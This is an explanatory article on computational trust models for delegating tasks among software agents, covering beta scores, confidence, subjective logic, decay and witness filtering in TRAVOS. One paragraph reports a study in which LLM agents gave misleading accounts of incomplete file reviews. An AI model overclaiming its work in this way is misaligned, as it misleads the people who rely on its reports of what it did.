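# Computational trust models for allocating tasks among software agents

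## What a trust model does when one agent delegates to another

A computational trust model is a procedure that one software agent uses to estimate, from records of past behaviour, how well another will carry out a task. A software agent is a program that pursues goals with some freedom in how it does so, and a multi-agent system is a group of such programs that exchange services, divide up work or compete. Researchers started building trust models for these systems in the 1990s and drew on sociology, psychology and economics. The same problem has come up again with agents that run on large language models and hand parts of a job to one another.

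The agent that needs a task done is the truster, and the agent it is judging is the trustee. The truster has to estimate how well the trustee will do the task because it usually doesn't know the trustee's abilities and intentions. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey of the early research, attribute this uncertainty to open systems, where agents belong to different owners with different aims, join and leave at any time, and may offer the same service at different speeds or standards. Griffiths (2005), in *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust*, notes that an autonomous agent that takes on a task may delay it, do it to a lower standard or never finish it.

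When one agent assigns a task to another, trust is better understood broadly, as the truster's expectation that the trustee will do the task well, whatever might cause it to fail. The trust score expresses this expectation as a number, often a probability of success. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or return a favour, when it could gain more by defecting. That definition is a little narrow for assigning tasks, because a perfectly honest agent can still be a poor translator.

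### The delegation cycle

Suppose agent A needs a series of documents translated, and agents B and C both offer to translate them. A has given B ten jobs, and B succeeded in nine. A has given C two jobs, and C succeeded in both. A recorded each outcome as 1 if the translation was acceptable and 0 if it was not. A new document now needs translating.

A first has to find out which agents could do the work. In *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), a proposed method for delegation among agents, each agent publishes a list of the skills it is willing to handle. A lightweight classifier labels the incoming task with the skill it needs, and only agents that have declared that skill become candidates. B and C have both declared translation, so both are candidates.

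Next A scores each candidate. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation assessment*, divide scoring into three steps that most trust models share. The truster rates each recorded interaction, pools the ratings into an opinion of the trustee, and derives a single number from that opinion. In the simplest models the number is the average rating. Other models use the record to estimate an unknown probability of success, which leads to the beta calculation.

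If A uses only its own dealings with B and C, the result is direct trust. A can also build a reputation for each candidate from the reports of witnesses, which are other agents that describe their experience of a trustee. Direct trust is based on work that A has rated by its own standard, but A may never have dealt with the candidate. A can then use reputation, though a witness may mislead it. Ramchurn and colleagues make the same distinction, but say they do so mainly to make the models easier to study.

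A trust score does not show how much evidence it is based on. An agent that succeeded in two jobs out of two has the same average as one that succeeded in two hundred out of two hundred, but A should not treat them alike. Many models therefore also keep a confidence value, which grows with the amount of evidence, whether favourable or not. Griffiths gives the example of two candidates with scores of 0.5 and 0.50001. The gap may reflect a real difference between them, or only that the truster has dealt with one of them more often or more recently.

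A then applies a rule to choose between the candidates, either taking the one with the highest score or weighing the scores against other factors. Griffiths's agents combine trust scores with advertised price and quality. In a worked example, the preferred candidate changes when the truster shifts weight from success towards cost and quality, even though the trust scores stay the same. A may also decide that neither candidate is good enough and keep the document.

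After the trustee does the work, A has to establish how it went. This step is easy to get wrong because the trustee usually knows most about the work, and A may mistake its account for the outcome. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on six language models reviewed sets of files in 1,200 runs. In half the runs the agent had to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents, and in the other half it had to work alone. The researchers logged which files the agents read. Delegation increased how much of the material the agents covered, but incomplete reviews were still misleading. If A recorded a 1 whenever the trustee claimed success, it would be scoring claims rather than outcomes, so it needs its own check, such as having a second translator read a sample.

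Last, A updates its scores. In Griffiths's model, the truster compares the result with what it expected and moves the score up or down. It ignores the size of the difference, which is hard to measure for something like quality, and because the model has to keep overhead low. The score starts at a prior, which Griffiths sets high for optimistic agents and low for pessimistic ones. A score that receives no new evidence drifts back towards that prior, which is one form of decay.

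A uses the new score when it next chooses an agent, but it collects outcomes only from the agents it employs. If it sends the next ten documents to B, it will know much more about B and nothing more about C. In Griffiths's simulations, agents that kept one overall score per trustee and always chose the highest typically ended up with a single partner for a given type of task. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a study of how language models rely on imperfect partners, treats delegation as a way to gather information as well as to get work done. The information is better when the truster can see what each partner contributed than when several partners produce one joint result.

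### Why advertised ability is not enough

A could skip most of this if it could believe what B and C publish about themselves. Language-model agents find one another through protocols that include descriptions of ability. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card listing its skills, and under MCP, a server lists its tools with their inputs and outputs. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that these descriptions show how to make a request but not whether it will succeed. A dependable translator and an incompetent one that overrates itself can publish identical cards.

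Adding a self-declared quality rating makes delegation worse, according to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026). When tasks go to the agent that claims the highest quality, agents have a reason to inflate their claims, and the most dishonest agents get the most work.

Griffiths simulated grid computing, in which the owners of computers share processing power over a network. Thirty agents each generated 500 tasks and had to find others to run them, in a population that mixed reliable and unreliable agents. Over ten runs, choosing the partner with the highest advertised quality led to an average of 1,313 failures per run, and choosing the cheapest led to 3,902. Choosing at random did better than both. Trust scores did best, provided the agents compared them on a scale of more than about ten levels. The agents that went by advertised quality even received the lowest quality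 of any method, because the unreliable agents tended to advertise high quality and then perform poorly. Griffiths built that tendency in, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real markets, but wherever the worst agents make the boldest claims, an agent that believes advertisements will do worse than one that ignores them.

In *CADMAS-CTX*, the skills an agent advertises determine only whether it is eligible for a task. The probability of success varies with the agent, the skill and the circumstances of the task, including how hard it is and whether it depends on other steps.

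### What the score stands for

There are two main accounts of what A's score for B means. The more influential comes from the social scientist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust in 1988 as a subjective probability. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) quotes his definition in full. For Gambetta, trust is the probability one agent assigns to another performing a particular action. The first agent assigns it before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever could, and in a context where the action affects its own actions. A would have little need for trust if it could check every sentence as B wrote it, or if nothing A did depended on the translation.

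The best reason for this account is that a truster can use a probability in several ways. A can estimate it from outcomes, compare B and C on one scale, and multiply it by the value of a good translation. A can also check whether its scores were accurate, since about nine in ten of the jobs it scored at 0.9 should succeed.

Marsh's thesis goes on to develop a formal model of trust for artificial agents, early versions of which Marsh had published from 1992, and Taylor and colleagues count it among the first computational trust models. Marsh separates three quantities. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition to trust, which comes from all its past experience. General trust is its trust in one particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent in a particular situation. The values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but excluding +1, because in Marsh's view complete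 trust would be blind, and blind trust involves no judgement of the trustee at all. The central formula is

$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \hat{T}_x(y)$$

Here $x$ is the truster, $y$ the trustee and $\alpha$ the situation. $U$ is the utility $x$ expects from the situation, $I$ is how important the situation is to $x$, and $\hat{T}_x(y)$ is an estimate of general trust in $y$ that draws on similar past situations. If the result exceeds a cooperation threshold, $x$ cooperates.

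Marsh's product mixes how reliable the trustee is with how much the truster stands to gain, so it is not quite Gambetta's probability. As Marsh acknowledges, it also behaves oddly with negative numbers, giving a distrusted agent a positive score when the situation has negative utility. Griffiths, who builds on Marsh, avoids both problems by keeping trust between 0 and 1 and considering the truster's preferences only when the truster makes its choice. In *Can We See It?*, a chapter of a later textbook, Marsh recalls settling on numbers because computers could use them, and suggests that trust may not be a matter of probability after all.

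Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, had by then turned a doubt of this kind into an argument. They concede that if trust were only a subjective probability, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right to call the word redundant. But on their account the probability is derived from something else, a set of beliefs about the trustee and its circumstances. To trust B with the document, A must believe that

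- B is able to translate it well (competence);
- B will actually do so, which for an agent with goals of its own means that B intends to (disposition, or willingness);
- A needs B for this, or is at least better off relying on B than not (dependence);
- the translation will get done thanks to B (fulfilment).

They add a belief that B will not change its mind, and another that B knows it can do the job. They also give a formula for the degree of trust:

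$$\text{trust} = \text{opportunity} \times \text{ability} \times \text{intention} \times \text{persistence}$$

Each factor is the strength of A's belief on that point, and multiplying them assumes they are independent. Opportunity covers conditions outside B, such as whether the source file is legible.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's best reason for keeping the parts separate is that the same overall probability of success can call for different remedies. Suppose A expects C to fail. If C lacks legal vocabulary, a glossary might help. If C abandons jobs when better-paid ones turn up, A needs a contract with a penalty. If the files reach C corrupted, replacing C will change nothing. Swapping the values for ability and intention in the formula leaves the product the same, though A ought to respond differently. Castelfranchi and Falcone also hold that a truster might reasonably delegate in one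 such case and refuse in another, even at the same overall probability. This is harder to accept if the truster cares only about whether the next document succeeds. The breakdown is clearly useful over a long series of documents, because the cause of a failure affects whether it will happen again.

Ramchurn and colleagues object that this approach takes knowledge of other agents' motives for granted, and that reasoning about every factor can take a lot of computation. A's log shows the same 0 whether B could not do the job or did not bother. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest basing the core beliefs on learned scores and reputation, which would combine the two accounts. Griffiths's model does something similar. It adopts the four beliefs listed above but tracks numbers for success, cost, timeliness and quality, so the truster learns in what respect a job went wrong, though still not why. Outside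 computing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates competence from willingness and gives both as clear conditions of trustworthiness, while philosophers disagree about whether the trustee must also have the right motive.

### Wrong estimates, wrong choices and failed tasks

A's delegation can go wrong in the score, in the choice or in the work itself, and researchers measure these separately.

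Estimation error is the gap between a trust score and the trustee's real chance of success. In a simulation, the designer sets the real chance and can calculate the error directly. Outside simulations, the real chance is unknown, and the best substitute is to compare scores with outcomes over many jobs. Some estimation error comes from the form of the score. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) notes that a single score for each agent, pooled over all its skills, is steady but biased when agents specialise. For example, a translator that is good at French and bad at Finnish gets a middling score, which is too low for French and too high for Finnish.

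Regret is how much worse the chosen agent is than the best one available for the task. It depends on how A ranks the candidates, so large estimation errors need not cause any regret. For example, A can overrate B and C by the same amount and still pick the better one. A small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal candidates, but the resulting regret is also small. Estimation error can do harm even when there is only one candidate. Ramchurn and colleagues describe work by Brainov and Sandholm on contracts that no authority enforces, in which two agents that misjudge the trust between them make offers that are too high or too low, and both end up worse off.

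Good estimates do not guarantee good decisions either. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish a truster that overrates the trustee from one that rates it correctly but risks too much on a low probability of success. Better scores would correct only the first error. An agent can also be too cautious. If it grows more careful after a partner's failure, it may look well calibrated, as *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* observes, yet use safeguards that take more resources than they save. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, a truster should stop gathering evidence about the trustee when getting another piece would take more resources than its value to the decision justifies.

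The failure count is the number of delegated tasks that failed, such as Griffiths's figures of 1,313 and 3,902. It can be measured without knowing any agent's real ability, and it is probably what A's owner cares about most. But it depends on luck, the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the available candidates as well as on A's judgement. If every translator in the pool is bad, A can choose the best one every time and still have many failures.

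Suppose A gives the new document to C because C has no recorded failures, and C fails at the task. C's failure count goes up by one. A cannot tell from this single outcome whether it had overrated C or whether B would have been the better choice.

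## Turning past outcomes into a trust score

A chose C over B because it compared only success rates, and two out of two is higher than nine out of ten. But an agent that fails half its jobs will still succeed at two in a row a quarter of the time. A needs a rule that also accounts for the number of jobs, and the most common one comes from elementary probability theory.

### The beta model

In the beta model, each trustee has a fixed probability of success, $p$, which the truster does not know. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) uses the model for agents that form temporary organisations to solve problems none of them could solve alone. Its truster starts with a uniform prior, so before the first job it considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

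For any given $p$, the chance of a particular sequence of $m$ successes and $n$ failures is $p^m(1-p)^n$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this chance. Since the prior is the same everywhere, the truster's belief about $p$ after seeing the record is

$$f(p \mid m,n) = \frac{p^{m}(1-p)^{n}}{\int_0^1 u^{m}(1-u)^{n}\,du}$$

Statisticians call this a beta distribution with parameters $m+1$ and $n+1$. The trust score is its mean, which is also the probability that the next job succeeds. For whole numbers $a$ and $b$, the integral of $u^a(1-u)^b$ from 0 to 1 equals $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, so the mean works out as

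$$\frac{(m+1)!\,n!}{(m+n+2)!}\times\frac{(m+n+1)!}{m!\,n!}=\frac{m+1}{m+n+2}$$

B's nine successes and one failure give a score of 10/12, or 0.83. C's two successes give 3/4, or 0.75, although its record was perfect. Based on these scores, A would have sent the document to B.

The formula in effect starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. These made up half of C's record but only a sixth of B's, so they pulled C's score much further towards 0.5. Four successes out of four would have tied C with B, and five out of five would have put it ahead. C has since failed at the new document, so its score is now 3/5, or 0.60.

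A only has to store two counts for each agent, and the order of the outcomes makes no difference. But A must call every job either a success or a failure, which Teacy and colleagues concede is a simplification. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) lets a single job add a fraction to each count. If B delivers an accurate translation a day late, A might add 0.7 to the successes and 0.3 to the failures, and B's score would fall from 0.833 to 0.823. Jøsang and Ismail also let a valuable job add more than 1 in total, so that jobs of negligible value have little influence. But a job that adds 10 to the counts makes the estimate look as reliable as ten separate jobs would, although A has observed only one.

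### How sure the truster can be

The score of 0.75 that C had after two jobs is also the score of an agent with 74 successes and 24 failures. To tell such agents apart, Teacy and colleagues compute a confidence value alongside the score. They choose a margin of error $\varepsilon$ and ask how much of the beta distribution lies within that margin of the score $\tau$:

$$\gamma=\int_{\tau-\varepsilon}^{\tau+\varepsilon} f(p\mid m,n)\,dp$$

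With a margin of 0.1, C's confidence before its failure was the share of the distribution between 0.65 and 0.85. The density was $3p^2$, so this share was $0.85^3-0.65^3$, or about 0.34. B's confidence was about 0.67. An agent with no record has a confidence of 0.20, because a fifth of the uniform prior lies between 0.4 and 0.6. These figures mean little without the margin. If A doubles it to 0.2, B's confidence rises to 0.95 and C's to 0.69, even though A has no new evidence about either.

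The integral depends on the score as well as on how much evidence A has. C's failure gave A a third outcome, yet A's confidence in C stayed at 0.34. An extra outcome tends to narrow the distribution, but this one also moved the score from 0.75 towards the middle of the scale, where the distribution is wider for the same number of outcomes. For the same reason, A's confidence in an agent with five successes and five failures is about 0.51, compared with 0.67 for B, which has done the same number of jobs. In TRAVOS, the truster uses confidence to decide whether to rely on its own experience or ask other agents.

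Another approach folds the doubt into the score itself. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe software that settles contradictions when several language-model agents write to the same memory. It keeps a trust score for each agent and ignores how confident the agents say they are. The basic score is the plain success rate, with 0.5 for an agent that has no record. For high-stakes decisions the software replaces this with the lower end of the Wilson 95% interval, a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the record:

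$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of outcomes, $\hat p$ is the plain success rate and $z$ is 1.96. For a perfect record the formula simplifies to $N/(N+3.84)$, so C scores 2/5.84, or 0.34. B scores 0.60.

| | B, 9 of 10 | C before its failure, 2 of 2 | C after it, 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
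| Beta score | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Confidence, margin 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

C's confidence and its Wilson bound were both 0.34 by coincidence. The confidence is a share of a distribution, while the bound is a success rate that C probably exceeds.

The Wilson bound gives agents with short records much lower scores than the beta score does. C would have needed six straight successes to overtake B under the Wilson bound, instead of five. An agent with one success out of one gets only 0.21. Scoring short records this low is sensible when one bad job could do serious harm, but a truster that ranked all its candidates by the bound would rarely give a newcomer the work it needs to raise its score.

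Jlassi and colleagues tested their software on three sets of conflicting claims. On a synthetic set, it chose correctly in 69% of the cases it decided. When the researchers replaced learned trust with a fixed value of 0.5, that fell to 63%, and the share of cases the software could decide fell from 58% to 33%. On real rumours from social media, trust contributed little. The sources in the synthetic set clearly differed in reliability, and a record of past outcomes ought to help most under those conditions. The tests support keeping such a record, but they are not evidence for the Wilson bound in particular because they did not compare it with other ways of scoring.

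### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, Jøsang built subjective logic on an older mathematical theory of evidence. Subjective logic uses three numbers, one more than TRAVOS. A truster's opinion about the statement "B will do this job well" consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which always add up to 1. Uncertainty is the part of the total that the evidence has not yet assigned to belief or disbelief.

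The three numbers translate directly into the counts of the beta model. Jøsang and Ismail give the conversion, which for $m$ successes and $n$ failures amounts to

$$b=\frac{m}{m+n+2},\qquad d=\frac{n}{m+n+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{m+n+2}$$

B's record becomes a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. C's record before its failure gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The conversion can be reversed, using $m=2b/u$ and $n=2d/u$, so it loses no information.

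An unknown agent has an opinion of (0, 0, 1), while one with five successes and five failures has (0.42, 0.42, 0.17). Both have a beta score of 0.5, but A knows nothing about the first agent and has good reason to think the second is mediocre. Unlike the confidence integral, $u$ depends only on the number of outcomes, so C's uncertainty fell from 0.5 to 0.4 when it failed.

To get a single score from an opinion, the truster adds part of the uncertainty to the belief:

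$$E=b+a\,u$$

The fraction $a$ is what the truster would expect with no evidence about this agent. For a question with two possible answers, Jøsang's starting value is 1/2, which reproduces the beta scores of 0.83 and 0.75. Later versions of subjective logic call $a$ the base rate and let the truster set it from population statistics. Suppose A knows that translators in this market succeed in 80% of jobs. C's score before its failure would then have been 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.90, and B's would have been 0.88. B's lead over C therefore depended on the uniform prior. C scores higher whenever the base rate is above 0.75, and in that case A's choice of C was defensible.

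When two opinions give the same score, Jøsang ranks the one with less uncertainty higher. B would therefore have ranked above C if C had succeeded four times out of four. He cites the experiments behind the Ellsberg paradox, in which most people prefer to bet on a known proportion of coloured balls in an urn over an unknown one, even when symmetry makes both bets equally likely to win. This is evidence about human preferences, but it doesn't give a truster with a hundred documents still to assign a reason to avoid the agent it knows less about, and the truster might do better to find out how good that agent is.

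The three numbers are most useful when a truster has to combine several opinions. Jøsang gives rules for this, including one for two steps that must both succeed. Under that rule, the scores multiply as ordinary probabilities do, and the truster also gets the uncertainty of the combined result. For a truster that only needs to score individual agents, subjective logic with the default base rate adds little to the beta counts except a clearer display.

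### Updating the old score directly

Griffiths takes a different route and keeps no counts in the score. If $T$ is the old score, the rules as printed for a success and a failure are

$$T \leftarrow T+\omega_s\,T(1-T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \leftarrow T-\omega_f\,T(1-T)$$

The weights $\omega_s$ and $\omega_f$ depend on the truster's disposition. Optimists raise a score more after a success, and pessimists lower it more after a failure.

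In both rules, the score changes in proportion to $T(1-T)$, so it changes most at 0.5 and barely changes near 0 or 1. With a failure weight of 0.5, one failure lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.375, but lowers a score of 0.99 only to 0.985. The next table follows one agent through eight successes and then a run of failures. Both methods start at 0.5, and both of Griffiths's weights are 0.5.

| Record so far | Beta score | Griffiths's rule |
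|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 8 successes | 0.90 | 0.993 |
| 8 successes, then 1 failure | 0.82 | 0.989 |
| 8 successes, then 5 failures | 0.60 | 0.948 |
| 8 successes, then 8 failures | 0.50 | 0.838 |

After eight successes followed by eight failures, the agent still has a score of 0.84. A harsher truster also reacts slowly to failures. With a failure weight of 1, each failure squares the score, and five failures still leave the agent at 0.80. Scores near zero are just as hard to move, so a good agent that starts with a run of bad luck recovers slowly.

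The factor $1-T$ in the failure rule causes the problem. It is useful in the success rule because it stops the score from passing 1, but a failure rule needs only the factor $T$ to keep the score above 0. Without $1-T$, the first failure in the table would have cut the score to about 0.50, which is arguably too severe but at least large enough a drop for A to notice.

Griffiths leaves the choice of rule to the system's designer and reports similar simulation results with similar functions. The advantage Griffiths found for trust scores therefore probably doesn't depend on the exact formula, although those functions may share the weakness. Griffiths also stresses that the scores are only comparative. A can use them to rank agents, but a score of 0.84 doesn't mean an 84% chance of success, so A can't check it against how often an agent succeeds.

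Other models use fuzzy sets, in which a result can belong to several categories to different degrees. *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation* (Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, 2004) compares the utility of what a trustee delivered with the utility of what it had agreed to, and rates the difference as Bad, Average or Good. A truster might rate B's handling of price as Good to degree 0.6, Average to degree 0.25 and Bad to degree 0. These levels give a range of expected results, and trust is 1 minus the largest loss in that range. *Trust Evaluation and Establishment for Multi-Agent Systems* (Aref, 2018) uses the labels Low, Medium and High, with bell-shaped curves that determine how far a number belongs to each. It combines direct trust, witnesses' reports and recent gains through a table of rules. Fuzzy sets suit qualities such as lateness, which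 have no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable. But a designer has to draw the curves and write the rules, and a membership of 0.6 can't be checked directly against outcomes because it is not a probability. Jøsang distinguishes fuzzy logic, which applies definite measures to vague statements, from subjective logic, which applies uncertain measures to definite statements.

### Letting old outcomes fade

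In the beta model, a success from two years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. That is right only if the agent hasn't changed. B's owner might switch it to a cheaper language model, or give it so much work that it starts skipping steps, and its long record would then hide the decline.

Decay reduces the weight of old outcomes. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, the truster multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before it adds each new outcome. An outcome from $k$ jobs ago then has weight $\lambda^k$, and the truster still stores only two numbers. An outcome loses half its weight after $\ln 0.5/\ln\lambda$ jobs (its half-life), which is about 6.6 jobs for $\lambda=0.9$.

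Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the effect with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Without decay, the agent ends with a score of 0.5, even though it has failed 25 times in a row. With $\lambda=0.9$, its score drops below 0.5 at the seventh failure.

A smaller decline is harder to spot. Suppose B has successfully completed 36 of the 40 jobs A gave it, and its real success rate then drops from 0.9 to 0.4. Another translator's score and real success rate are both 0.75. The table gives B's average score as A keeps sending it work.

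| Jobs since the decline | No decay | $\lambda=0.9$ | $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Without decay, B's average score stays above 0.75 until the sixteenth job. With $\lambda=0.9$, it falls below 0.75 at the third. Each job that goes to B instead of the other translator adds 0.35 expected failures, so the delay leads to nearly six extra failures without decay and about one with it.

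In the column for $\lambda=0.5$, where the half-life is too short, B's average score was only 0.70 even while it was succeeding nine times in ten, so A would often have preferred the weaker translator. This happens because decay limits how much evidence A can accumulate. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show that the decayed counts can never add up to more than $1/(1-\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.9$ the limit is ten outcomes, and for $\lambda=0.5$ it is two. With $\lambda=0.5$, an agent with a thousand straight successes therefore has the same score (0.75) and confidence (0.34) as C did after two. A single failure then lowers its score to 0.50.

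ElSalamouny and colleagues work through a similar case in which a truster with $\lambda=0.5$ gives an agent a score of 0.75 after five successes, while a truster without decay gives it 0.86. One further failure lowers these scores to just under 0.50 and to 0.75. Whether the first truster is overreacting depends on how often agents really change.

Buchegger and Le Boudec, who designed a reputation system for peer-to-peer networks, suggested setting $\lambda$ to $1-1/k$, where $k$ is roughly the number of outcomes over which the agent's behaviour stays the same. A truster that expects agents to stay the same for about ten jobs would use 0.9. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that the truster must then estimate $k$ instead, and has no method for doing so.

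Their own analysis replaces the fixed success rate with a hidden Markov model, in which an agent switches at random between internal states that the truster cannot see. In their main example, the agent has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and they vary its chance of staying in the same state from one job to the next. They then calculate the decayed score's average squared error in the long run. When the chance of staying is below one half, it is best not to use decay, because the agent changes so quickly that the average over its whole history predicts the next outcome better than its latest outcomes do. When the agent never changes, decay only discards useful evidence. Decay helps with agents that change occasionally and then stay as they are for a while. Even then, the best value of $\lambda$ is hard to choose, and for very stable agents a small mistake in it can raise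 the error sharply. The figures come from one artificial agent, but decay fails at both extremes for reasons that apply generally.

Decay over time, unlike decay per job, can adjust the score of an agent that has gone quiet. Jlassi and colleagues let a trust score drift towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so an agent at 0.90 that receives no new outcomes falls to 0.70 after a month and 0.60 after two. Griffiths's scores similarly drift towards the truster's initial value, closing a fixed fraction of the gap at each step. But a score that has drifted to 0.60 looks the same as one that an agent earned by succeeding in 60% of a thousand jobs. If A halves the counts of successes and failures instead of the distance to 0.5, B's nine successes and one failure become 4.5 and 0.5. B's score falls only to 0.79, and its uncertainty rises from 0.17 to 0.29 because A now has less evidence about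 B.

Discounting by calendar time also affects busy and idle agents differently. Suppose A halves the counts every 30 days. For an agent with one job a month, this is the same as $\lambda=0.5$, and A can never gather more than two outcomes' worth of evidence. For an agent with ten jobs a day, the counts can grow to more than 400 outcomes, and a sudden decline will take weeks to show. If A learns that B has switched to a new model, it can discount the whole record at once instead of waiting for old outcomes to fade.

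Aref adds a quicker response to failure. The basic trust score $T$ runs from −1 to 1, and a failure lowers it in proportion to $1-|T|$, so highly trusted agents lose very little, as under Griffiths's rule. To compensate, the truster suspends an agent as soon as it does an unsatisfactory job, for a period that depends on the harm done, and takes account of witness reports in the meantime. If the agent has really changed, the suspension prevents a run of further failures while its score is still too high. An agent that failed by chance returns with most of its score intact.

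### What the formulas take for granted

All these rules depend on an accurate log of outcomes. Suppose A's checks miss one failed translation in five. An agent that succeeds half the time will then appear to succeed 60% of the time, and more jobs won't correct the error. After a thousand jobs, A's score for the agent will be close to 0.60 with a confidence close to 1, because the confidence integral accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, not for mistakes in the log.

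The tasks also have to be comparable. Teacy and colleagues assume that all the tasks in a record involve similar obligations, and say that a truster should assess different kinds of task separately. Even within one kind of task, the way A assigns work can distort the records. If A gives B the hardest documents because it trusts B most, B will accumulate failures while an agent that gets only simple letters keeps a clean record.

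The beta score, its confidence value and the Wilson bound all assume a stable success rate, and decay only loosens that assumption. ElSalamouny and colleagues consider the assumption untenable for real agents and recommend hidden Markov models instead. But a four-state model requires estimating twelve transition probabilities and four success rates, and A's log for B contains only ten outcomes.

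## Using other agents' reports

A has logged ten outcomes for B and three for C. Other agents have hired the same translators and kept their own logs, so A can ask these witnesses for reports. Because reports take effort to collect, a TRAVOS truster asks for them only when its confidence in its own score is below a set threshold.

The simplest method is to add the witnesses' counts to A's own and apply the beta formula to the total. Suppose a witness, D, reports that C succeeded at 18 of 20 jobs. With A's own two successes and one failure, that makes 20 successes and three failures, so C's score rises from 0.60 to 21/25, or 0.84. C is now just ahead of B, and A's uncertainty about C has fallen from 0.4 to 0.08.

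Teacy and colleagues point out that pooling gives A the same score and confidence as seeing every job itself, provided that the trustee behaves the same way towards everyone and the witnesses report their experience accurately and truthfully. Either condition can fail. C might use its best model for D because D pays more, so D's honest report will mislead A. Or D might be C's business partner and exaggerate how well C performed. D must also judge success as A does. If D only needs the gist of a document, it will accept translations that A would reject.

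Pooling also goes wrong if A counts the same job twice because reports of it arrive by two routes. *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006), a doctoral thesis on TRAVOS and a successor to it, proposes brokers that add up the records of all the agents in an organisation. A truster can then get the whole record in one message, but it must not also question a member whose jobs are already in the broker's total. It also can't tell which members are accurate, only how accurate the broker is overall.

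### How one witness can swamp the rest

When a truster adds up the counts that other agents report, the agent reporting the most jobs has the most influence. Teacy and colleagues illustrate this with a truster that already has a lot of evidence and receives one of two reports. The table shows the beta parameters, which are the counts plus one.

| Evidence | Success parameter | Failure parameter | Score |
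|---|---|---|---|
| Existing evidence | 540 | 280 | 0.659 |
| Modest report | 200 | 200 | 0.500 |
| Inflated report | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 |
| Existing evidence and modest report | 740 | 480 | 0.607 |
| Existing evidence and inflated report | 5,540 | 5,280 | 0.512 |

Both reports give the trustee a success rate of 50%. The report claiming fewer jobs moves the score about a third of the way towards 0.5, while the inflated one moves it nearly all the way. A witness can therefore dominate the estimate by exaggerating how many jobs it observed, and A cannot check the real number.

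### The TRAVOS filter

TRAVOS judges a witness by how well its earlier reports predicted what the truster later saw. The truster divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, such as five bins of width 0.2, and finds the bin that contains the score implied by the new report. It then looks up all the earlier occasions on which this witness gave a report in the same bin, about any trustee, and the truster went on to deal with that trustee. Suppose $s$ of those dealings succeeded and $t$ failed. The accuracy of the report is the share of the resulting beta distribution that lies inside the bin:

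$$\rho=\int_{\text{bin}} f(p\mid s,t)\,dp$$

If a witness's reports of around 0.7 precede success about 70% of the time, $\rho$ approaches 1 as the evidence builds up, but if they precede success only 30% of the time, it approaches 0. For a witness with no history, $\rho$ starts at 0.2, the width of one bin.

The truster then shrinks the report towards a state of no information. It takes the mean $E$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reported distribution and moves both towards those of the uniform prior, which are 0.5 and $\sigma_0=0.289$:

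$$\bar E=0.5+\rho\,(E-0.5),\qquad \bar\sigma=\sigma_0+\rho\,(\sigma-\sigma_0)$$

Last, it converts the result back into counts and adds them to its own:

$$\bar m=\frac{\bar E^2(1-\bar E)}{\bar\sigma^2}-\bar E-1,\qquad \bar n=\frac{\bar E(1-\bar E)^2}{\bar\sigma^2}-(1-\bar E)-1$$

Shrinking the standard deviation instead of the counts cuts large reports much more than small ones. The inflated report in the table lists almost 10,000 jobs. It would count as fewer than two jobs if it came from an unknown witness, and as only about 220 even if it came from a witness with an accuracy of 0.9.

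Teacy's thesis gives an example in which a truster needs a supplier of web content. Supplier X has completed all three jobs the truster gave it and scores 0.80. Supplier Y has completed 18 of 29 and scores 0.61. The truster has too little confidence in X's score, so it asks three witnesses about X.

| Witness | Report on X (successes, failures) | Seen after similar reports | Accuracy | Counts after filtering |
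|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15, 46 | 11, 4 | 0.005 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Q | 4, 1 | 22, 10 | 0.78 | 2.52, 0.76 |
| R | 3, 0 | 18, 8 | 0.74 | 2.06, 0.18 |

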